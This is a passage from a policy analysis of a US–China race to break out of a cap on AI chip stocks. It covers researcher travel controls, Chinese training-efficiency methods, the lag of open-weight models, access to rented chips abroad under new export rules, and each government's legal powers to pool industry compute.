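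Whether such losses would matter depends on the size of the run. In the earlier example, the United States finished a 10^27 FLOP run 124 days before China, so staff losses would have to delay American preparation by that long to cancel the lead. For a 10^26 FLOP run, the lead was only 12 days, and a disruption as short as the one in June could cancel it.

China would lose fewer people this way because it employs few foreigners. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one had gone the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China has introduced a visa for scientists and generous grants to attract more of them.

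China is also making it harder for its own AI experts to leave. Top AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad since early 2026. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) reports that the government has now extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, though it hasn't banned travel altogether. General rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). So Beijing already has a list of the people it would want for a breakout and a way to keep them in the country.

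These controls could backfire over several years. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays Bloomberg's view that ambitious researchers may emigrate early in their careers, before the rules apply to them. American policy is also discouraging people. Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (2026) reports that a judge blocked a $100,000 fee on some skilled-worker visas, but the government has proposed another of $103,265. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a Singapore-based analyst, expects famous researchers to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers move less. Li thinks the main loss would be tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and can't get from a paper.

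### How Chinese laboratories save compute

The work in a training run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text:

> training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and a token is a word or part of one. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter in use, and working out how each of those parameters should change takes about four more.

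The biggest saving comes from using only part of the model at a time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas using every parameter would have taken 18 times as much.

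That factor of 18 exaggerates the benefit, because a model that used all its parameters would also perform better. DeepSeek published a fairer comparison of its previous model, V2, which used 21 billion parameters per token, with an older model that used all 67 billion of its parameters. V2 performed better and took 42.5 percent less chip time per token to train. But it used less than a third as many parameters per token, so the reduction in chip time was much smaller than the reduction in arithmetic. Sending tokens between blocks on different chips also takes time, which is a particular problem for China because some of its chips have slow links.

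Chinese developers also use less precise arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication in 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chips' rated speed compared with 16-bit. In smaller tests, prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of a 16-bit version's. The main run still reached only about 35 percent of the chips' rated 16-bit speed, slightly below the 40 percent in the earlier example. Huawei's 910C doesn't support this 8-bit format, but the newer 950 does.

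Another method reduces the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. This computation normally grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a quick scan to choose 2,048 earlier tokens and applies full attention only to those. At the end of a 128,000-token text, it makes about 60 times fewer detailed comparisons, though the scan still covers every earlier token. DeepSeek-V2 had already cut the memory a model needs for earlier text by 93 percent. That memory reduction may matter more to China than the reduction in computation, because high-bandwidth memory limits the number of chips it can make.

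Moonshot also found in tests that a training rule called Muon needed about half as much compute as the standard one. Kimi K3 also uses a new way of passing information between layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model using this method matched a standard model with 20 percent less training compute. Multiplying all these savings together would be a mistake because developers measured them against different starting points and some overlap.

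Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, also saves compute, because another developer has already done part of the work. In a DeepSeek test, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 47 percent on a mathematics exam when it learned by trial and error, and 72.6 percent when it learned from the answers of DeepSeek's much larger R1. US officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that the gap between the two countries' models would probably be bigger without distillation.

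Distillation is less useful in a breakout. It can bring a follower close to a model that already exists, but a country trying to get ahead needs something better than any model it can copy. The other side would also have trouble copying a secret model, because nobody outside the project could use it.

### Final runs and research costs

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for costing $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this from 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour, and its technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips, about 90 times the advertised cost. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a company can use the same chips for many models. But a country starting a breakout from nothing would have to pay for much more than the final training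 run.

American laboratories also spend far more on research than on final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work besides the final training of released models.

Finding efficient methods doesn't always take this much compute. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 improvements used in DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3. Developers could have made about half of them on eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. But among the improvements that took a lot of compute, the amount needed doubled each year.

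Small experiments can also miss the methods that matter most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest efficiency gain since 2012 came from the switch to the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use, and that this gain grows with the size of the training run. This favours the country that can test ideas at scale. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers have repeatedly named access to computing power as a core limit on competing at the frontier.

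### Does efficiency make up for fewer chips?

A method that reduces the compute needed for the same model helps both countries if both have it. The table shows how such a method would change the earlier example, a run of 10^27 FLOP after 60 days of preparation.

| Compute needed | US breakout, shared method | Chinese breakout, shared method | China's lag, shared method | China's lag, method only in China |
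|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81 days | 205 days | 124 days | 124 days |
| Half | 70 days | 132 days | 62 days | 52 days |
| A third | 67 days | 108 days | 41 days | 28 days |
| A seventh | 63 days | 81 days | 18 days | 0 days |

When both countries use a more efficient training method, China's lag shrinks in days, but its training run still takes seven times as long as the American one. If both use the efficiency gain to train a more capable model instead of finishing sooner, the lag doesn't shrink. To match the American time, China would need a sevenfold efficiency gain that the United States didn't have.

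That seems unlikely as long as Chinese laboratories publish so much. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and keep their own improvements secret, so they probably have access to more of the good methods. They certainly use the main one, which is to activate only a fraction of a model's parameters at a time. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with published weights, uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion.

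China could stop publishing before a breakout, and it has a strong incentive to look for a method that needs far less computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that AI needs so much computing power because developers designed it around existing chips, and that a different design could weaken US export controls. The United States would find such a method hard to anticipate, but would also benefit as soon as American researchers discovered or copied it.

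### How far apart the models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the gap. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, while the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A public closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had first reached 337 on the index 93 days earlier.

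The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's parameters on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so the measured lag depends on the date of measurement.

Most other measures give longer lags. The table includes averages from Epoch AI and an estimate by Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It also includes Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which compares the length of tasks models can complete, and the forum post *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks.

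| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Combined index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The last two rows are probably the most informative. Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, but they don't have the questions in private ones. The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some of China's apparent progress comes from familiarity with the tests. That comparison predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the current gap on private tests may be smaller.

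Some comparisons show almost no gap. Willison reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, another index ranked it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in Arena, where users vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote them. A 39-point lead means winning about 56 percent of votes. But most users ask fairly easy questions, so the votes may not reflect differences in research ability.

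These measures cover only models that companies have released. Suppose American companies finish a model five months before releasing it, Chinese companies finish theirs one month before, and the public lag is three months. The real lag would be seven months. If Chinese companies waited longer than American ones, the real lag could be close to zero. An open-weight comparison also ignores any closed Chinese model that is better than Kimi. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a government planning a breakout would start from those private models.

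The size of the gap gives a rough check on China's efficiency. Suppose both countries have the same methods, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and chip stocks grow 2.5-fold. Each country's effective computing power then grows 7.5-fold a year, and the follower reaches the leader's current level after:

> lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(7.5)

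With the national ratio of 7 to 1, the lag would be about 12 months. With Parrack's estimate of 3.5 to 1 for individual laboratories, it would be about seven and a half months. The public measures mostly show a shorter lag, which leaves some room for distillation or greater Chinese efficiency. The private benchmarks show about the lag that the difference in chips would predict. So there isn't much sign that China, with its smaller stock of chips, has a large efficiency advantage.

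### When AI systems do the research

Goujon and colleagues describe how frontier laboratories have begun to use their own models to develop the next ones faster. If this goes far enough, the size of a country's research workforce will depend on how many AI researchers its chips can run, as well as how many people its universities train.

A simple model shows how this would change the balance. Suppose the speed of research depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments:

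> research speed = √(researchers × computing power)

If China had twice as many researchers and a seventh of the computing power, the United States would do AI research about 1.9 times as fast as China. If AI systems replaced the human researchers and each country ran them in proportion to its chips, China's larger pool of graduates would no longer matter, and the United States would be seven times as fast.

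The equal weighting is only an assumption, and real laboratories are some way from replacing all their researchers. If experiments are the bottleneck, thousands of extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips, and the country with more chips would again have the advantage. The main exception would be research that needs little computing power. Barnett's finding about eight H100s suggests there is a lot of this research, so AI researchers could help China find efficient methods even with a small chip stock. They could also do some of the work of adapting training software to Huawei's chips, for which China now has too few experienced engineers.

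The quality of the AI models doing research also matters. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones. During a breakout the United States could cut off Chinese access to its best models, leaving China to rely on its own. An American order like the one in June would also stop foreign staff in the United States from using those models, even if they kept their jobs.

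A cap on chip stocks would reverse much of this shift. With 100,000 H100e each, both countries could run about the same number of AI researchers, and the differences between their human experts would matter again.

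## Could either country use chips located abroad?

During a breakout, American companies could probably keep using most of the chips they own in other countries. Losing those chips would delay the United States by only a few days, because it has so many at home. China depends much more on chips located abroad. More than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025 was abroad (about 1 million H100e), and the US government could probably cut off much of it within days or weeks. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 may cut off a large part of it even if nobody attempts a breakout.

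### Three ways to use foreign chips

American cloud companies own data centres in many countries, but public data give only an upper limit on how many AI chips are in them. According to customs records, about 18 percent of recent AI computing power ended up outside the United States and China. If that percentage applies to the world total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, 3.6 million H100e were outside the two countries. Foreign companies own some of these, so American companies must own less than 3.6 million.

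The number of advanced chips in the Gulf could grow quickly. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and a deal letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If those were Blackwell chips, they would add about 1.25 million H100e a year, slightly more than all Chinese chipmakers produce. The full campus could power roughly 4.5 million H100e.

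Chinese companies also run data centres abroad, but they can't freely fill them with the best American chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), confirmed in May that restricted chips for a company headquartered in China need a licence even if the data centre is outside China. The rules leave a gap in the United States itself, where Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre and use it from abroad. Those chips would be nearly useless to Beijing in a breakout, since Washington could shut the site down the same day.

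Most of China's foreign capacity probably comes from renting, although Zakaria's estimate of about a million H100e abroad may include chips at some Chinese-run sites. Malaysia is a major location. *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal investigation that found giant data centres from Johor to Senawang supplying Nvidia computing power to China's leading AI companies. Individual rentals can be much smaller. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, or about 5,750 H100e.

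### The legal position at the end of 2026

Until November, a Chinese company could usually rent chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud wasn't an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In April 2026, Epoch AI still described such rental as generally permitted, subject to end-use limits and checks against sanctions lists.

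Congress had started to close this gap. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369–22 on 12 January (Caixin Global, 2026). A similar bill had passed the House in 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. The new bill was still going through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues listed it among legislation still to come.

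BIS didn't wait for it. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that they know will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

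> 12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

INF Tech's rental was about seven times larger than that. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need more than a century to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, but only 38 days for one of 10^24, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Splitting a large rental between several sites wouldn't necessarily avoid the rule, because BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one.

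The rule has several exceptions and soft spots:

- BIS decides licence applications case by case, so some rentals may continue.
- The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.
- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, as Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains.
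- Data centres that already had Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence "or face future export restrictions".

The last of these may reflect a weakness in the law. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that existing controls don't clearly cover rented computing power, and that the bill would give BIS secure authority over it. For now, BIS regulates the movement of chips to a data centre, and its main threat against an uncooperative owner is to cut off future chips, so an owner that expected no more chips anyway would have less to lose. Morrison Foerster also says some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

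Even so, companies reacted before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused related loans, and that some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives an estimate of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled. Zakaria's million H100e is therefore probably too high for 2027.

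### What foreign chips would add to a breakout

In the earlier example, China used 200,000 H100e at home for a 10^27 FLOP training run, which took 145 days. If it could add a tenth of its one million H100e abroad, the run would take 96 days. Adding all of them would cut it to 24 days, close to the 21 days for the United States. Using all of them is an extreme upper limit, because the chips have many owners and users, and much of their speed would be lost to slow links between sites.

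The benefit also depends on how long the chips stay available. The table assumes that China carries on at home after losing them.

| When China loses the foreign chips | Training time with 100,000 H100e abroad | Training time with 1 million H100e abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Before training starts | 145 days | 145 days |
| After 7 days | 141 days | 110 days |
| After 14 days | 138 days | 75 days |
| After 30 days | 130 days | 24 days (already finished) |
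| Never | 96 days | 24 days |

China could carry on after a cut-off because it could copy the unfinished model home beforehand. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of LongCat 2.0, takes up about 19 terabytes if the developer saves 12 bytes per parameter, which is enough to resume training. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would move that in a little over four hours. If China made regular copies, it would lose only the use of the chips and perhaps a day's work.

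The 90-day grace period in the November rule would be too long in an emergency. In the extreme case, with 60 days of preparation, China would go from decision to finished model in 84 days, before the grace period ended.

China might also use foreign chips more cautiously. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them abroad. Corvino estimated that all the models and AI services in China need about 431,000 H100e, so a million H100e abroad could in principle run them and free the chips at home for training. A cut-off would then interrupt chatbots and other services, but Beijing could accept that and continue the training run.

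### Who could cut off whom

The company that operates the chips can act fastest, since it can close a customer's account or switch off the machines. An American cloud company would almost certainly obey an order from Washington. In June, Anthropic disabled two models for every customer to comply with such an order. A company based elsewhere would have to weigh the lost rent against its need for more Nvidia chips, and some may have closer ties to China than their locations suggest. The chief executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with thousands of chips unaccounted for, is under scrutiny for such ties.

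If the operator refused, the host government could cut the power or send in the police. It could also force a site to keep running against the owner's wishes. Washington would have a lot of influence over the host government. The November rule lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports. But China is a major trading partner of Malaysia and its neighbours, and could threaten them too. A government under pressure from both might stall for a few weeks, which could give China enough time.

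Withdrawing technical support would disable chips only slowly. Smuggled chips already run without service from Nvidia, so installed chips evidently don't need it every day. BIS's May guidance let legitimate data centre operators keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), and BIS could end that permission. If a fifth of the chips then failed each year and nobody repaired them, only about 8 percent would be gone after 145 days, so a single training run would hardly be affected.

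China lacks comparable leverage over American chips abroad because it supplies neither the processors nor most of the software. It could pressure host governments or attack the sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. Egan recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, partly for security.

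The United States would lose little by following that advice. Even if it could use a tenth of the 3.6 million H100e outside the two countries, its training time would fall only from 21 days to 16. The loss could be larger if the Gulf sites reach their planned size, or if a cap leaves each country with few chips at home.

Nobody has tried to cut off foreign chips during a breakout, so the durations below are guesses.

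| Chips | Who could stop their use | How long they would probably stay usable |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in an allied country | Host government | The whole training run |
| American-owned, in the Gulf | Host government | Probably the whole run, with more political risk |
| Rented by China from an American company | Cloud company, on US orders | Hours to days |
| Rented by China from a company in a third country | Cloud company or host government | Days to weeks |
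| In a Chinese company's own data centre abroad | Host government | Weeks, perhaps longer |

It would be unwise for Beijing to rely on any of its chips abroad for a run of several months, or for Washington to assume that China would lose access to them in the first week.

### Counting by location, owner or user

A cap on chip stocks has to assign each chip to a country, and a chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents could belong to any of the three. Suppose that the United States and China each have 1 million H100e at home, owned and used by their own companies. In addition:

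- an American company owns 200,000 H100e in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer;
- an Emirati company owns 300,000 H100e in Abu Dhabi and rents them to an American developer;
- a Chinese company owns and uses 100,000 H100e of Huawei chips in Indonesia.

| Counting rule | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 600,000 |
| Owner | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | 300,000 |
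| User | 1.3 million | 1.3 million | 0 |

Under a cap of 1.2 million H100e, each country could add another 200,000 if the treaty counted chips by location. If it counted them by owner, the United States would already be at the limit. If it counted them by user, both countries would exceed the cap.

Counting chips by owner, location or user changes the total much more for China than for the United States. The five largest American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 72 percent was located in the United States. China's total was just over 1 million H100e by owner, about 2 million by location and 2.8 million by user.

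A chip's location is the easiest thing to check, because inspectors can visit a building and customs officials can record what enters a country. But counting chips by location would reward both countries for building their next data centres abroad. Ownership is easier to disguise, since a company can buy chips through a subsidiary or a front company. The US Bureau of Industry and Security tries to address this by looking at where the ultimate parent company is headquartered.

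Neither the location of a company's headquarters nor the location of its operations shows who would be in charge in a crisis. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find that companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam's companies hold one, while its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection establishes government control.

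A count of chips by user comes closest to measuring what a country could put into a breakout, but is the hardest to keep current. A cloud company can reassign a cluster to another customer in an afternoon, so inspectors would need its customer records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has to estimate how much computing power leading developers use, which it treats separately from how much they own.

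The two governments would probably prefer different rules for counting rented chips. American officials would want to count them as Chinese, since China might use them for a few decisive weeks. Chinese officials could reply that the chips shouldn't count toward China's allowance, because the United States can switch them off.

A treaty could count each chip abroad against the allowances of both the owner's country and the user's. In the example, this would bring the United States' total to 1.5 million H100e and China's to 1.3 million. Neither country could gain by moving chips to a third country. However, the Malaysian rental would use up 200,000 of each country's allowance, so the rule would strongly discourage ordinary cloud business between the two countries.

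## Which government could turn its industry to a breakout faster?

China could probably order its companies into a breakout sooner than the United States, and would face less open opposition. But the United States would gain more from pooling its companies' chips. A head start of a few weeks could win China a race to finish a fairly small training run, but wouldn't be enough for a large one unless Beijing also took a much bigger share of its country's chips than Washington did.

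The earlier examples simplified by giving both countries 60 days to prepare. In that time, a government would have to decide to attempt a breakout, take control of chips, bring researchers together, get rival companies to share their methods, and keep going despite objections.

### Making the decision

Either country's leader could decide on a breakout after talking to only a few people. Xi Jinping heads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, and could settle the matter in private with the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee. An American president also has a lot of freedom. Donald Trump, for example, left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 without a vote in Congress.

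The American and Chinese leaders would have different powers once they decided on a breakout. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation. The legislature's standing committee must normally approve a mobilisation, but the cabinet and the military leadership can act first and report afterwards if they see a direct threat to national security.

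An American president would probably rely on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. A stopgap law moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Trump signed it on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

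Congress has sometimes missed the deadline. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists lapses from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all the fighting in the Gulf War, and from October to November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, but the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place orders under old ones. A president who wanted the option to break out quickly could therefore sign a standing contract for computing power in advance.

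### Taking control of the chips

The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, force companies to accept contracts, and decide how they allocate goods and services. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the power to prioritize government orders is well established, while the other two are largely untested. Courts might not let the government demand something a company doesn't already sell, such as a model retrained without its safety restrictions.

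Computing time should be easier to demand. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already rent it out, so a priority order for a large block of chips would have a fairly strong legal basis. The act also protects companies from lawsuits over other contracts they break to comply. The government would have a weaker case with Meta, which uses most of its chips itself.

Seizing the data centres outright would be much harder, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, he did not rely on that power, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later.

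Congress may tighten the rules further. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill, approved 41–0 by a House committee, that would limit the compulsory powers to declared emergencies and disasters. A president can declare a national emergency without Congress, so the limit wouldn't prevent a breakout, but it would probably make one harder to carry out in secret.

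Chinese companies have fewer grounds for refusing government demands. Large private firms have party committees, the state holds small stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, and it owns the main telecommunications carriers, which run many data centres. Under its military-civil fusion policy, the government has also spent years building ties between technology companies and the armed forces. These ties would help it find suppliers, though a company with a military contract doesn't normally hand over all its computing capacity.

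Beijing's orders about chips have had mixed results. In 2025 regulators told large companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia made for China, and told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. The government can enforce such rules in data centres it funds. But smugglers kept supplying Nvidia chips to other customers, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia when it couldn't complete a training run on Huawei chips.

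### What pooling would add

Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The US government could therefore reach the equivalent of about 14 million H100 chips through those five companies.

No single AI project uses nearly that many chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of those in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The range depends partly on how long companies take to install chips after buying them. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Much of the rest went to other cloud customers, to smaller developers, and to systems that choose advertisements and social media posts.

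Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI uses 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving customers and research, including training. The table shows how long a run of 10^28 FLOP would take at 40 percent of rated speed, as assumed earlier.

| Chips assigned to the American run | H100e | Training time |
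|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research half | 870,000 | 333 days |
| Everything OpenAI used | 1.74 million | 166 days |
| Everything the five largest developers used | 6.1 million | 47 days |
| Half the American stock | 7 million | 41 days |

A project with half the national stock would have eight times as much computing power as the half of OpenAI's that goes to research, and the government would not have to buy any chips. Renting that much for 41 days would cost about $14 billion at $2 per H100e-hour, the price DeepSeek used to calculate its own costs. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027, so the project would be expensive but affordable. The smaller run in the earlier example, which used a tenth of the stock for 21 days, would cost about $1.4 billion.

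The real gain would be less than eightfold because the chips are spread over many sites and include Google's and Amazon's own designs as well as Nvidia's. Engineers would have to adapt their training software, though Anthropic has experience with all three kinds of chip.

The gain from pooling may also shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started with 20 percent of the world's computing power and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Pooling would then add little, though the government would have fewer companies to persuade.

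China would probably gain less than the United States from pooling its computing power. By Parrack's estimate, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, while the United States as a whole has about 7 times as much as China. If both governments pooled everything, the American project's advantage would double.

One argument for China is that it may have more idle chips than the United States. If only 20 percent of China's chips are in use, as Corvino guessed, using them all would multiply the active stock by five. But a government couldn't use chips in transit or in half-finished clusters within days.

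The country's chips are also hard to combine. China would need about 25 sites the size of Horinger to hold its 2 million H100e, and it probably has only a few that large. Many of the data centres that local governments competed to build are small and have different owners and chips. Since 2022 Beijing has had a national plan to coordinate this construction, called East Data, West Computing. The plan helps move ordinary work to places with cheap power, but it is much less useful for a large training run.

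### Researchers and their methods

Beijing already controls foreign travel by its leading AI researchers and could order them to join a project. The American government can't normally stop a researcher from resigning. The DPA lets it set up a reserve of industry executives for national service, but its members are volunteers. Some researchers would refuse to take part. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company let its contract expire.

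American laboratories publish less than Chinese ones, so they would probably learn more from each other. They would worry about antitrust law, but the DPA offers some protection to competitors that make voluntary agreements with the government, although the company with the best methods would have the least reason to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes that this provision is among the few that never expire, so it would remain in force if the rest of the act lapsed.

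Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot are rivals too. Beijing could order them to share, but officials would struggle to tell whether a company had left out something important.

### Keeping the project going

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how far the American government can push an AI company. On 24 February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept its terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk.

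Anthropic sued, and a federal judge struck down one designation in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September, seven months after the ultimatum, an appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different law, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

An American breakout could finish long before a case like that ended. But Rozenshtein points out that courts can sometimes issue a temporary restraining order within days. He expects a company to obey a DPA order under protest, since refusing is a crime, and to ask a court to block the order immediately.

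The administration had more success with its June order, a secret letter sent without warning that led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need the government's permission in practice. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing system without a basis in law. Both may be right, because companies can comply with a threat even if a court would never uphold it.

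These successes are weak evidence about a breakout, though, because a company can withdraw a model in an afternoon, whereas training one takes months of willing work by engineers. China's best-known interventions are weak evidence too, because they also stopped something. Regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading, and removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores within days of its New York listing.

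Shareholders could object that a government project was costing them revenue, so directors might prefer a formal order to a voluntary deal. Washington couldn't yet rely on ownership instead. It holds stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026), and Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake, but a stake that small wouldn't let it direct the company.

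Congress could hold hearings, withhold funding or let the DPA expire. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators had condemned the threat to Anthropic by the day after the ultimatum. Chinese companies have no independent court or legislature to turn to, but they and local officials can still resist quietly by exaggerating what they have delivered or hiding what they own.

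### Does China really mobilise faster?

It sometimes does. China's factories raised mask production from about 20 million a day before the COVID-19 epidemic to more than 100 million by the end of February 2020. But the United States authorised its first mRNA vaccine that December, after spending billions of dollars on several candidates at once, and China didn't approve one of its own until March 2023. (It did have older types of vaccine much sooner.)

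China's chip industry has had similar trouble. The state set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and local governments added their own money. Wuhan backed a company called HSMC that promised to build an advanced chip factory for about $20 billion, but the project collapsed without producing any chips. In 2022, investigators detained several people connected with the national fund.

China seems to be fastest when the work is familiar and can be spread across many factories. It would therefore probably gather chips quickly, but the record gives little reason to expect its engineers to get an unusually large training run working sooner than American engineers would.

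How fast the American government can redirect industry has depended heavily on whether the country felt threatened. After Pearl Harbor, the government stopped civilian car production in about two months and turned the factories over to weapons. When Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him. The United States would probably respond to a Chinese breakout much faster than it could start one of its own, because discovering a Chinese violation would weaken domestic opposition to redirecting industry.

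### How much a head start would help

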